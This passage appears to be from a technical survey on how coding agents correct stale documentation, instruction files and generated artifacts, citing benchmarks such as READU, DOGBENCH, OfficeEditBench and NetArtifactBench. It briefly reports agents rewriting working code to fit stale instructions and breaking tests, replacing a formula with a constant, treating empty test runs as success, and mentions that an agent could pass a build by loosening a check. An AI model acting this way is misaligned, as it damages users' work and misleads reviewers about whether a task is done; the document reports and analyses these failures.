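READU raised 244 correct alerts and 81 false ones, a precision of 75%. On average, it took less than one minute and cost less than one cent per commit. It correctly patched 217 of the 244 genuine errors, so roughly two thirds of all its alerts led to a correct patch.

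Baek and colleagues did not measure READU's recall, the share of all documentation errors it found, because nobody had a complete list of the errors. Their comparison with other tools sets an upper limit. Codex Review found 44 genuine errors that the other two tools missed, and the other agent-based tool found 34 that only it caught, so READU missed at least 78 and found at most about 76% of the total. Excluding 23 typing and formatting slips from the errors it missed raises that limit to about 82%. True recall could be much lower, since all three tools may have missed the same errors.

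Tests with parts removed show what each stage contributes:

| Version of READU | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 244 | 81 | 75% |
| Without the internal checker | 74 | 35 | 68% |
| Without the external checker | 204 | 51 | 80% |
| Without the judge | 275 | 180 | 60% |

The judge removes 99 false alerts but also 31 correct ones, which is probably a good tradeoff for a tool that interrupts people at every commit. An agent finishing its own correction might do better to skip the judge and read the extra alerts itself. Many of the alerts the judge rejects are also real mismatches that predate the commit, and these would be useful in a periodic review.

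The results vary by project. Of the 244 correct alerts, 195 were in Ollama and AutoGPT, while precision in React was only 21%. Baek and colleagues also reported 66 errors to the maintainers of the six projects, some of them from an earlier run. The maintainers of Linux, Spring Boot and TensorFlow confirmed all 44 they received. Those of the other three projects had not replied.

### Missed updates and needless ones

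READU's filter shows how important it is to decide whether a change affects the documentation. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on that decision. Each of its 292 items presents a repository with either a code change or a reported gap in the documentation. In 205 items the documentation needs an update, and in 87 the agent should leave it alone. The table gives results for a held-out set, in which 82 items needed an update and 35 did not.

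| Agent | Needed updates it skipped (of 82) | Needless edits it made (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 3 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 5 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, OpenCode | 7 | 14 |
| GLM 5.2, OpenCode | 13 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, OpenCode | 16 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 17 | 5 |

The agents that skipped the fewest updates made the most needless edits. GPT-5.5 edited the documentation in 25 of the 35 cases where it should have left it alone, so its low number of skipped updates partly reflects a tendency to edit whether or not an edit is needed.

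Needless edits often began with a misleading clue, such as an internal name that sounded like a user-facing feature. Once an agent had decided to edit, it tended to look for a place to put the text without reconsidering whether anyone needed it. Agents often skipped needed updates after searching the documentation and finding nothing about a feature. They concluded that the project had left it out on purpose, when they should have added the missing text.

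An agent that decides to edit can also produce a defective or incomplete patch. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did best at avoiding serious defects, delivered a patch without one for only 39.0% of the needed updates. In an audit of 1,267 patches from all seven agents, 13.3% updated one page and left a related page stale. According to the working records, in 30.1% of cases the agent had stopped looking after it found the first plausible page.

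The "leave it alone" labels are the less reliable half of the benchmark. Some were assigned only because no related documentation change appeared within 90 days, and the maintainers may have forgotten to make one. Some edits counted as "needless" may therefore have been useful. Two of the benchmark's authors also work for a company that builds documentation agents.

### What a stale instruction file does

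Coding agents read an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session. An outdated line there can mislead the agent in every later session, including one meant to verify a correction.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested one stale line from each of three real projects. The first was a test command for a folder that had since moved, the second gave an old location for some code, and the third was a procedure that sent the agent to an old folder. Two Claude models fixed 22 planted bugs in 732 runs, with each line left stale, corrected or removed. The table shows how many runs used the outdated path.

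| Instruction | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

The agents followed a stale line when their task gave them a reason to use it. In the test-command case, every fix needed testing, so nearly every run used the command, but in the code-location case, no task needed the file that the line named. When Mehtiyev and colleagues removed the procedure, agents still guessed the old folder in a quarter of the runs, so correcting a line is safer than deleting it.

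The stale test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so the test program ran no tests and ended with an error. But the agents had passed its output through another command that shortened it, and the system reported success because that second command finished normally. In 19 of the 40 runs in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the stale command, its first check after fixing the bug ran no tests.

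The agents nevertheless fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs with the stale command, the same number as with the corrected one. On four of the eight tasks, Sonnet produced an identical patch in all 15 runs, whichever version of the line it had. The harm was in the work leading up to the patch, so someone who checked only the patch and its test results would see no difference. Sonnet typically needed 7.8 tool calls with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one, although that difference was not statistically conclusive. Two extra calls hardly matter for a single task. The more serious risk is that an agent will accept an empty test run as proof that its correction works.

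The agents also left the outdated paths in place, and none edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Of the 133 runs that used an outdated path, 130 found the right one, usually within a few steps. Only 21 mentioned the mismatch in the final report, and none suggested correcting the line. The agents were asked only to fix a bug, so this shows what they do by default, not what they would do if asked to correct the instructions.

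Unlike a wrong path, a stale coding convention doesn't produce an error that the agent can notice. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another, then had agents add a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex CLI changed working code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the change broke the project's original tests. An outdated instruction can therefore lead an agent to undo a correction that someone has already made in the code.

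Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code whenever it disagreed with the documentation and to report each disagreement. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, the rewrites stopped, and the agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs. But in every one of their projects, the file was outdated, not the code. If a team has just written a new rule and hasn't yet changed the code, agents following the same sentence would copy the old mistake. Asking agents to report disagreements is useful in either case.

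### How common are stale and diverging instruction files?

*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reports that DOCER flagged at least one stale reference in the instruction files of 23.0% of the 356 repositories it was run on. Only 230 of the 18,048 references were to something that had disappeared from the code, and the typical affected repository had just one.

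One of the two authors inspected 50 of the flagged references by hand and judged 32 to be stale, 12 to be false alarms and 6 to be unclear. The 23.0% is therefore partly inflated. But it leaves out references added to a file after its first version, and every stale statement that doesn't name a piece of code.

Many projects also keep parallel instruction files for different agents. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,387 files from 1,000 repositories. Among the more popular repositories that had such files, 42.2% used more than one format. In Dawarich, a location-tracking program, AGENTS.md specifies Prettier as the tool for checking JavaScript formatting, while CLAUDE.md requires Biome.

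Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic and found that 62 (16.1%) gave diverging guidance, though no pair flatly contradicted each other. Half of all the pairs covered different parts of a project, so some of the differences may be deliberate. Accidental differences can be hard to find because AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files in the same repository usually covered nearly the same topics but shared few section headings. An agent that corrects "Running tests" in one file could easily miss "Test commands" in the other.

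Maintenance is uneven too. In the part of the survey that tracked changes over time, 40.4% of files had only one recorded modification. These files aren't necessarily stale, since a file about a stable project may need no changes.

### A routine for a repository

The strongest evidence for dividing the work between commits and periodic reviews comes from a single repository. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) recorded 118 agent failures there over about six weeks, 48 of which involved stale documentation. An automated check at each commit compared the counts stated in the documentation with the actual numbers of items. In repeated tests, it stopped every stale count, and the error returned when the check was removed. But new kinds of stale text appeared within one to nine days of each new check.

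A monthly audit by a language model covered much more ground. At least 93% of its findings were correct, but a single run with Claude Sonnet 5.5 found only about half of the known stale statements. An earlier audit of the same kind had found 22 of the 47 real ones, which probably made the test easier. Neither method is enough alone, and a reasonable routine would combine them:

| When | What to check | What to do with a finding |
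|---|---|---|
| Every commit, by script | Paths in documentation and instruction files exist; stated counts are right; the documented test command runs at least one test | Block the commit, but allow marked exceptions |
| Every commit, by text search | Names and values that the commit removed from the code but that remain in the text | Show a warning, and read each match before editing |
| Changes to behaviour, by a model | Statements that the change contradicts; the same topic in parallel instruction files | Suggest a patch and show the conflicting passages |
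| Every month or so, by a model and a person | Paraphrased claims, missing topics, outside links, older mismatches | Correct them together |
| After an agent makes a mistake | The instruction that may have misled it | Correct the line if it was at fault |

External links belong in the periodic review because they can break even when nobody has changed the repository. Checks on generated files and running systems can supplement this routine, but they won't catch a false sentence in a README.

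The agent that corrects the code can do much of the commit-time work itself. After fixing the scoring function, it can search the text for words from the deleted lines, such as "blank", and read each match. When it has to work around a stale instruction, it should correct the line, or propose the correction in its final report if it lacks permission to edit it.

False alarms limit how much a project can check at every commit. Kiecker and colleagues accept missed errors in return for fewer false reports, citing research showing that developers stop using tools that waste their time. Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when real errors are rare. One of Panthaplackel and colleagues' best models caught 72.4% of stale comments, and 88.6% of its warnings were correct, but half the comments in the data were stale. If only 100 of 1,000 code changes left a stale comment, the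 model would catch about 72 of them and raise about 84 false alarms at the same error rates, so only 46% of its warnings would be correct.

READU's 81 false alarms amount to about one in every 74 commits, which most teams could probably tolerate, but in React, 11 of its 14 alerts were false. False alerts do more harm if an agent acts on them without review, because each one can become a needless edit that somebody has to review, translate and maintain. A team can record how many alerts from each check lead to a real correction, and run the least useful checks at the monthly review instead of on every commit.

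## Arranging a project so that corrections spread

Checks can reveal a stale copy, but a project can also be arranged so that most copies never need to be corrected separately. The methods system administrators use against configuration drift are a useful model.

### How operators handle drift

Operators declare the state they want, read the actual state of the machines, and compare the two. They resolve each difference by changing either the machine or the declaration.

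Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers, makes this comparison when an operator runs a command. HashiCorp's official tutorial *Manage resource drift* starts with configuration files that declare a server and a firewall rule allowing remote logins. Someone then uses Amazon's command-line tool to replace that rule with one that allows web traffic, but the configuration files still describe the old rule.

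The operator runs a "refresh-only" plan, which lists the differences without changing anything. An ordinary update would restore the old rule, because Terraform treats the configuration as correct. To keep the new rule, the operator has to add it to the configuration. The manual change had also cut off remote logins, so neither the configuration nor the running server was right on its own, and the tutorial ends with a configuration containing both rules.

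Terraform also keeps a state file, its record of the resources it manages. According to HashiCorp's *Run a refresh-only operation*, a refresh-only operation updates the state file to match the real resources. It does not change the configuration, so the next ordinary update would still undo the manual fix.

Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines, continuously compares its current state with a desired state, and programs called controllers move the first closer to the second. The official documentation page *Controllers* likens this to a thermostat turning the heating on or off to reach a set temperature. *Accelerating Control Systems with GitOps* (2025) describes Flux, a GitOps tool that does the same with a desired state declared in a Git repository, so an operator who corrects the repository has nothing else to update.

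These tools cover only what somebody has declared. HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform* notes that Terraform won't detect software that someone installs by hand on a virtual machine. In the 88.2% example, a check that reads only the project folder would likewise miss the agent's memory note.

### Agents that reconcile the two

A manual fix to a running system is often right, in which case the declared configuration needs correcting. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes NSync, an agent that writes such fixes back into the Terraform configuration. It starts from the cloud provider's log, which records changes no matter which tool made them. It ignores read-only commands and changes that didn't last, such as a server that was created and then deleted. A language model then edits the configuration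 to match the remaining changes. NSync checks the edit with read-only tools, because trying it on the live system would be unsafe.

The test used 372 changes to five public projects, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model. Averaged over the projects, NSync produced a correct configuration on the first attempt 80% of the time, compared with 49% for a general-purpose agent using the same model. Within three attempts, the figures were 97% and 71%. Outside a test, someone would have to work out which attempt was correct.

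The general-purpose agent relied on Terraform's ordinary plan, which treats the configuration as correct and proposes to undo everything that differs from it. The agent sometimes decided to apply the old configuration, which would have erased the fix it was supposed to record. NSync uses a report that lists only the resources that changed and where the configuration describes them. On one project, removing this report lowered NSync's three-attempt accuracy from 98% to 60%. The way a tool presents a difference can evidently mislead an agent about which side to correct.

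NSync has the opposite bias, because it treats every change to the running system as one to keep. Yang and colleagues leave it to future work to decide which changes to keep and which to undo. An agent correcting its own project also has to make that decision, because a mismatch between the README and results.csv doesn't show which file is wrong.

Reading the actual state can also go wrong. In *RIVA*, Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) tested agents on diagnosing faults in cloud systems while one monitoring tool silently returned empty results. Their system, also called RIVA, must check each property in two different ways before drawing a conclusion. For example, it might fetch a program's logs with the usual tool and then open the log files directly. With a broken tool, RIVA succeeded in 50.0% of cases on average, compared with 27.3% for a standard agent. With working tools, the figures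 were 43.8% and 28.0%.

Strangely, RIVA did better with a broken tool than with working ones. The two averages may cover different mixes of tasks, or the results may vary a lot between runs. Abuzakuk and colleagues also attribute most of the gain with working tools to dividing the job between two agents, not to the double checking. Even so, an empty result can mean either that nothing is wrong or that the check is broken. A project can guard against this by occasionally planting a stale copy and confirming that the check finds it.

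Davineni has the agent propose each fix in the repository first, so fixes don't need to be written back. The program shows the exact change before it opens a pull request, and only a person can merge the request. An automated test enforces this by failing if the program contains code that could merge a request. The reviewer still has to judge whether the new value is right.

### Generated copies and a build that fails

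The same steps work for an agent's artifacts:

| Step | For servers | For a report |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | Write the configuration files | Choose one source of truth and write scripts that generate the copies |
| Read | Query the running machines | Open the stored copies |
| Compare | List the differences | Regenerate the copies in an empty folder and compare them with the stored ones |
| Resolve | Change the machine or the configuration | Replace the stored copy or correct the source |

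The build is a good place to compare regenerated copies with the stored ones. It runs automatically, usually whenever somebody submits a change, to assemble and check the project. If a regenerated copy differs from the stored one, the build fails and nobody can merge the change until someone resolves the difference.

Suppose the agent in the 88.2% example had set up its project so that one command scores the 500 answers, writes results.csv and metrics.json, fills in the dataset card and the README table, and draws the chart. A script can't safely write the abstract or the conclusion, so the agent keeps a short list of their claims, each with a condition that the build can test. Later, the agent finds that the scoring program counted blank answers as correct, and fixes the program.

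| Place | How the project handles it | What happens after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| results.csv, metrics.json, dataset card, method's README row, chart | One command generates all five | The agent runs the command, which corrects them |
| "Nearly nine in ten" in the abstract | Condition: the score is at least 85% and below 90% | The build fails and names the phrase, and the agent rewrites it |
| "Beats the baseline" in the conclusion | Condition: the score is above the baseline's | The build fails and names the phrase, and the agent reconsiders the argument around it |
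| Memory note | It directs the agent to metrics.json for the score | The agent finds the new score, but has to remove any advice based on the old one |
| The other system's README row | The command generates it from that system's own answers | It stays at 88.2% |
| Old changelog entry | No script changes it | The agent adds a new entry |

The abstract, the conclusion and the memory note still need judgement. The build can show that a sentence is false, but not how to rewrite it or how much of the surrounding text has to change. It also misses any claim the agent never listed. An agent could make the build pass by loosening a condition, so a reviewer should see every change to the list.

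The arrangement also leaves fewer chances to miss something. At the 95% reliability assumed earlier, an agent that updates eight places separately gets them all right about 66% of the time. If one command handles five of them, only four steps remain, and the chance rises to about 81%. That figure doesn't include the effect of the conditions, which should make the abstract and the conclusion hard to forget.

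But a failing build can lead an agent to restore an error it has corrected. Suppose the agent changes the README to 80.0% by hand and leaves the scoring program alone. The build regenerates 88.2%, finds a mismatch and fails. The quickest way to make it pass is to store the regenerated file, which brings back the wrong figure. The general-purpose agent made this mistake with Terraform's plan. The error message should therefore tell the agent to work out whether the stored or the regenerated version is right before it changes anything.

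Nobody seems to have measured how many stale dependents this arrangement prevents in agents' reports, but its parts are in ordinary use. For example, the repository for *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (Shi, 2026) contains a script that redraws the paper's result charts from stored data files.

### Search indexes go stale too

Shi's paper covers another derived artifact, the index of program references that many coding agents search. After an agent edits the code, the index is out of date until something refreshes it.

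In one of Shi's tests, an edit renamed a function and updated the code that called it. A query immediately afterwards returned the new text of the calling code with a reference to the function's old name, a combination that had never existed in the project. An entirely old answer is at least consistent, and the agent can ask again later. A mixed answer looks current because it includes the new text, so an agent might try to repair a call that isn't broken.

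Shi made 150 edits to Gin, a web framework, and queried an index service called Codetrip during each update. When the service combined the current files with its latest finished index, it returned two unsafe answers, a mixed one and an invalid one after a deletion, each less than a millisecond after the edit. The index ended up correct in all 150 trials, so testing only the final state would have missed both failures.

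Codetrip returned no unsafe answers in another 150 trials that required every part of an answer to come from the same version of the project. Under this rule, the service may wait, report that no complete version is available, or give an answer that is entirely old or entirely new. The rule excludes mixed answers by design, which is a better argument for it than the trial results. The difference between two failures and none is weak evidence, because two failures would land in the same group about half the time by chance.

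Two other tools returned mixed answers in all 30 of their trials, though one of them refreshes its index only when the user asks. Shi, who also wrote Codetrip, tested only Go projects and didn't test whether mixed answers lead agents to make worse edits. The typical wait for a complete new answer was 0.7 to 1.2 seconds. An agent can easily wait that long before its final search for stale places, or it can search the files directly.

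### The patchwork problem

The conditions in the redesigned example cover two sentences, but similar rules can cover a whole program. In *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) study AI-written code in which each piece looks correct but doesn't fit the rest of the project. For example, a new function might read a setting that the project never defines. Their program builds eight maps of a project, covering things like imports, function calls, settings and data formats, and uses them to check eight rules, or invariants.

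They tested it on 336 pieces of code that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for 60 tasks from ten established projects, and on 43 public repositories containing AI-generated code.

| Invariant | Violations in the 336 pieces of code | Violations in the 43 repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Every name that the code uses has a definition | 2 | 62 |
| Every call to an internal function matches that function's definition | 3 | 177 |
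| Every outside package that the code imports is on the project's package list | 3 | 474 |
| Every setting that the code requires has a declaration | 12 | 148 |
| Every file, return value and data field that the code relies on exists | 29 | 270 |
| The program can reach all its code and handles errors consistently | 0 | 16 |
| The data that one file provides includes the fields that another file reads | 18 | 5 |
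| Every sensitive web address has the access check that similar addresses have | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 1,152 |

Type checks, the projects' tests and security scanners together missed 65 of the 67 violations. At least one violation turned up in 35 of the 43 repositories.

Some of the counts are uncertain. Mothukuri and Parizi confirmed by hand all 20 violations in the four categories with 2, 3, 3 and 12 cases. For the other 47, they adjusted the detectors to remove patterns of false alarms and left an independent audit for later. They give no accuracy figure for the public repositories. The package check relies on Python packages having the same name in the code as in the package list. Some common packages don't, so some of the 474 violations may be false alarms. The settings check covers only the repository, but many teams keep passwords and addresses on the server.

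The access check's zeros are also weak evidence that nothing was wrong. It reports a missing check only if at least 90% of similar addresses have one, so it can't report any exception in a group of fewer than ten addresses.

Tasks that cut across a project produced the most violations, about 0.45 per piece of code, compared with 0.16 for single-file tasks and 0.13 for ordinary multi-file tasks. (The paper gives these figures as percentages, but they fit its total of 67 violations only if they are averages.) Extra context didn't reliably help. The models produced 8 violations in 96 attempts when given only the task, and 24 in 72 when also given ten similar files, though the two groups contained different mixes of tasks and models.

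Both models date from 2024 and wrote code without an agent's ability to search and test, so current agents may well do better. The tasks weren't corrections, but the same rules could help with corrections, because an agent that renames a setting in one file and forgets to rename it in another would break one of the rules.

The blog post *The Patchwork Problem* shows how to run such checks in Codex after every edit, sending any error messages straight to the agent, and again on each pull request. A check after an edit can raise a false alarm if the agent has changed the code that sends some data but not yet the code that receives it. It is therefore safer to treat the post-edit check as a warning and let only the pull-request check block the change.

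### Keeping track of intermediate work

Agents also produce intermediate work that later artifacts depend on, such as extracted text, notes and plans. *StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) ties extracted text to the version of the file it came from. *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026) proposes keeping versions of the intermediate documents. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents LLM-Wiki, which turns source documents into linked pages and maintains them.

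| Design | What it records | How it handles a change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | A fingerprint of the file that each extracted text came from | It marks text from a changed file as stale and extracts it again | Tested on two benchmarks |
| Rosen and Rosen | The version, status and dependencies of each intermediate document | It replaces the earliest affected document and regenerates those that depend on it | Proposed data model |
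| Ming and colleagues | Links between pages, their sources, and an "error book" of past mistakes | It adds new documents to existing pages, but has no method yet for outdated facts | Tested on four question-answering benchmarks |

The fingerprint in StagedWorkspace is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes whenever the file does. In tests on questions about US Treasury documents, agents that could use both the extracted text and the original files answered correctly 8.3 to 12.1 percentage points more often than agents limited to the less useful of the two. Every version of the system that provided extracted text also kept it up to date, so these tests don't measure how much the stale labels helped. On 57 separate file-editing tasks, agents scored higher when they could review their changes before submitting.

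Rosen and Rosen give the example of a system that uses summaries of evidence, a list of criteria and an implementation plan to write a memo on expanding telehealth. Later, a new requirement bars the expansion from adding to the budget in its first year. If the system edits only the memo, the criteria and the plan stay out of date, and the next memo may repeat the old recommendation. In their design, the system revises the criteria first, marks the old version as superseded, and regenerates the plan, the recommendation and the memo. It leaves the evidence unchanged. An agent that finds both versions of the criteria can tell from the label which one is current.

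LLM-Wiki is closer to self-correction, because it finds errors in its own pages without a user pointing them out. After each batch of documents, a program fixes mechanical faults such as links to missing pages. At longer intervals, a language model repairs claims that the sources don't support and pages that contradict each other.

Each entry in the error book describes an error, its cause and a rule for avoiding it, such as never linking to a page that isn't in the index. The system adds the rules to its instructions for later batches. When a recheck no longer finds the error, the system closes the entry and apparently stops using the rule. The error could then return, as stale counts did in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository after a check was removed.

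Links to missing pages made up 29% to 64% of the errors detected in four collections of documents. Unsupported claims and contradictions made up 8% to 20%, but the system checks only a sample of pages for contradictions and may miss many.

Removing the error book lowered LLM-Wiki's scores on three sets of questions by 3.4 to 4.0 points, on a 100-point scale of how closely an answer matches the right one. That test removed the rules and the repairs together, so it doesn't show which helped. The source documents also stayed the same throughout, so the results don't show whether LLM-Wiki can carry a corrected fact to every page that uses it.

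### What the arrangement costs

Setup can take more work than the comparison. *Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) describes tfdrift, a program that sorts Terraform drift by severity. At first, it could scan only 20% of the test workspaces because files containing their settings were missing. Finding such files automatically raised that to 85%. LLM-Wiki also has to run a language model on every source passage before anyone can ask a question. For a short report that nobody will update, a careful search is probably less work than a set of scripts.

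False alarms are another problem. Of the 62 changes that Bhagvanthakur planted, 34 were routine automatic adjustments to the number of servers. Reporting only the two most serious levels reduced the alerts from 62 to 17, and a list of expected changes reduced them to 12. Either way, the program caught seven of the eight security changes. (The paper gives this as 94%, but seven out of eight is 87.5%.) It had rated the eighth, a change to the software that runs a cloud function, as medium severity, so it did not report it.

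Generated reports can also cause false alarms. A chart file may contain the date it was drawn, so two charts that look identical can differ as files. The build can compare the plotted numbers instead of the files, or remove the date before comparing them. It shouldn't ignore the chart altogether, because it would then also miss real errors, such as a bar of the wrong height.

A more serious problem is that an error in the source now spreads to every file generated from it. If the agent breaks the scoring program, one command puts the wrong score in all five generated places, and the build passes because they match. Separate copies would have kept the old score, and somebody might have noticed the mismatch. The source therefore needs its own tests, such as one confirming that a blank answer earns no points. A reviewer should also see how a change to the source affects the generated files,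 because a one-line edit to the scoring program that looks harmless may move the score by eight points.

Finally, most prose can't be generated from data. A template could switch between "beats the baseline" and "falls short of the baseline", but somebody would still have to find out why the method did worse.

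## Testing whether an agent finishes its corrections

A tester can measure how completely an agent corrects an error only by knowing beforehand every place that must change and every place that must not. The simplest way to know this is to build the project for the test. With the 88.2% example, that could take five steps:

1. Write a program that generates the linked artifacts from the 500 marked answers, including the dataset card, the chart, the abstract and a memory note.
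2. List every dependent with its correct new content, and every protected item, such as the other system's genuine 88.2%. Keep the list where the agent can't read it.
3. Introduce the error at the source and carry it into every dependent, so that the files agree with one another and are all wrong.
4. Trigger the correction.
5. Score omissions, damage and completion separately.

The test is easier if the tester plants the error in only one copy, because the agent can then find it by noticing that two files disagree.

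The tester could instead give the agent the faulty scoring program and ask it to write up the results. The error and its copies would then be the agent's own work, but the abstract would differ between runs, so someone would have to list the dependents for each one. Who made the error can also affect the result. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models rejected a wrong claim more often when it appeared to come from outside than when the identical text appeared in their own reasoning. A tester who uses both kinds of project should therefore report their results separately.

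Rosen and Rosen sketch a similar test for their versioned documents. It would start from a known dependency graph, introduce deliberate revisions, and score how accurately a system flags stale artifacts and leaves unrelated branches alone. They report no results.

### OfficeEditBench

OfficeEditBench, which Wu and Wu published in September 2026, is a good model for most of these steps. In each of its 170 tasks, an agent must make a limited change to existing spreadsheets, presentations or text documents. Each task has a contract with five parts: the starting files, the request, the evidence the agent can consult, a specification of what it may change, and a program that checks the result. The program accepts the files only if they contain every required update and every protected feature still matches the starting files.

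The contract in the electricity task also requires the slide chart to remain editable, so a picture of a corrected chart presumably wouldn't pass.

Wu and Wu tested three products and froze the results on September 26, 2026. The last three columns of the table show how many tasks each product passed completely.

| Tier | Tasks | What the agent edits | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
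| Easy | 50 | One place in one file | 43 | 29 | 42 |
| Medium | 70 | Business files, some of them linked | 37 | 35 | 44 |
| Hard | 50 | A spreadsheet, a presentation and a document together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three products passed the medium-tier electricity task, so they can evidently carry one correction through a workbook and a slide deck when the request names the fact to correct. On the hard tier, WorkBuddy delivered valid files in 46 of the 50 tasks, Doubao in 50 and Codex in 49, but none passed any of the tasks. The hard-tier files are also much larger, with up to 220,000 spreadsheet rows, 142 slides and 104 pages.

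Wu and Wu give gpt-6-sol as the model label for Codex. For WorkBuddy they give only a product version, 5.3.14 on the medium tier, and they don't name the model behind Doubao.

### Failures that look like finished work

Three of WorkBuddy's failures on the medium tier would be easy to overlook. In one, the chart was correct and the right cell held the correct average, but the cell no longer updated when the source data changed. The person who ran the test said WorkBuddy had replaced the formula with a constant.

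In another task, WorkBuddy changed a rule so that a delay of 15 minutes or more counted as late. A flight that was exactly 15 minutes late was still listed as "on time" in the summary and the timeline.

In the remaining case, WorkBuddy edited too much. It correctly changed a deadline to 30 days after acceptance, but dropped the condition that the invoice must comply with the rules. Codex passed the task with the average, and no product passed either of the other two tasks.

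WorkBuddy failed 33 medium tasks. In 11 it only missed required updates, in 8 it only changed protected content, and in 14 it did both. A test that checked only the required updates would have passed the 8, and one that checked only the protected content would have passed the 11.

Some of the damage is slight. On the easy tier, Codex made all 50 requested changes but failed eight tasks because a hidden worksheet became visible, which many users might not mind.

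### What a score of zero means

The hard tasks that Doubao and Codex delivered had between 34 and 63 checks each. An agent that passed each check independently with 95% probability would pass every check on such a task only 4% to 17% of the time, so an agent can get a very low strict score even when its work is nearly right.

These products were not nearly right, though. On the required updates alone, they averaged between 35 and 44 points out of 100, and none of them made every required update in any hard task. The combined score for most hard tasks is

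score = 0.8 × required updates + 0.2 × protected content

with each part on a scale of 0 to 100. The averages were 45.9 for WorkBuddy, 43.5 for Doubao and 51.3 for Codex. An agent that returned the starting files untouched would get 20, because it would have damaged nothing.

Some checks may also be too strict. In one medium task, Codex put the exact electricity figure in a chart, and the checking program rejected it because the reference answer was rounded. In another, Codex correctly explained that it had excluded cancelled flights but didn't use the exact phrase the program required. Nobody has completed an independent human review, so similar mistakes could affect the hard tier. All 49 sets of files that Codex delivered in that tier failed the check on unrelated document text. Codex may have damaged every document, or the check may reject harmless differences.

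The small number of tasks also leaves a product's true pass rate uncertain. If the 50 hard tasks were independent, failing all 50 would put the 95% upper bound on that rate at 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 6%. But the tasks are variations on only four workspaces, with 12 or 13 tasks in each. In the extreme case, all the tasks in a workspace succeed or fail together, so there are only four observations and the bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. The published results don't show where between these two figures the right bound lies.

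The table is also a poor basis for ranking the products, because Wu and Wu did not test them under the same conditions. Retry rules differed, WorkBuddy's hard run was exploratory, and Doubao's hard results came after reruns and corrections. Wu and Wu can't rule out that an agent had access to the answers in some runs.

### When the agent has to find the fault

*Can AI Agents Detect and Repair Artifact Drift in Network Experiments?* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents NetArtifactBench, a benchmark of 52 records of computer network experiments. Each record has a planted inconsistency and some valid claims that the agent must preserve. Unlike in OfficeEditBench, where the user says what to change, the agent knows that it has to repair the record but must find the fault itself. A program compares the result with a hidden list of required diagnoses, repairs and protected claims.

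Zhang and colleagues ran 23 combinations of model and program five times on every record, and 65.3% of the 5,980 results passed. GPT-5.5 in Codex did best, with 81.9% on its highest reasoning setting, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Cursor with 80.8%. The table shows each program's pass rate, averaged over the models used in it.

| What the repair requires | Codex | Cursor | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
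| Correct one visible contradiction | 98.9% | 93.8% | 60.8% |
| Correct several visible contradictions | 97.8% | 86.5% | 49.3% |
| Follow an explicit link between items | 78.0% | 80.2% | 47.3% |
| Carry one correction to several artifacts | 49.3% | 40.0% | 23.3% |
| Infer a link that no artifact states | 26.3% | 28.4% | 17.0% |

The last two rows matter most for partial corrections. Even Codex, which repaired nearly every individual contradiction, completed only about half of the corrections that had to reach several artifacts.

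Some results failed for reasons other than omission. Of the 2,076 failed results, 68.5% lacked at least one required diagnosis or repair, 33.6% failed a check on content that should have stayed, and 22.6% were in an invalid format; some failed in more than one way. In one case, the record claimed without evidence that a filter system blocked certain traffic from end to end. The agent replaced this with the claim that the traffic was not blocked, which was also unsupported.

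### Comparing errors found with errors reported

A tester can check whether agents finish corrections they start themselves by using the same project several times and varying only how the error is discovered.

| Trigger | What the user writes | What the agent has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Full correction | "Blank answers shouldn't count, so the score is 80.0%" | Which places to change |
| Problem only | "The scoring counts blank answers as correct" | The new score and the places |
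| Bare rejection | "Something is wrong with these results" | The error, the new score and the places |
| No report | "Please add another system to the table" | That anything is wrong, and all the rest |
| No error | The same request, in a project without the error | Nothing, so any "correction" is damage |

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar scale for software, from a user who explains how to fix a fault to one who says nothing about it, but reports results only for the user who says nothing. In October 2026, the researchers had ten agents build 73 software features in stages, each extending the agent's own earlier code. When an agent had failed one stage, it went through the next without noticing the error 94.9% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most features (49.3%) but missed 95.2% of its earlier errors. Hunyuan 4 Preview missed the smallest share,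 90.2%.

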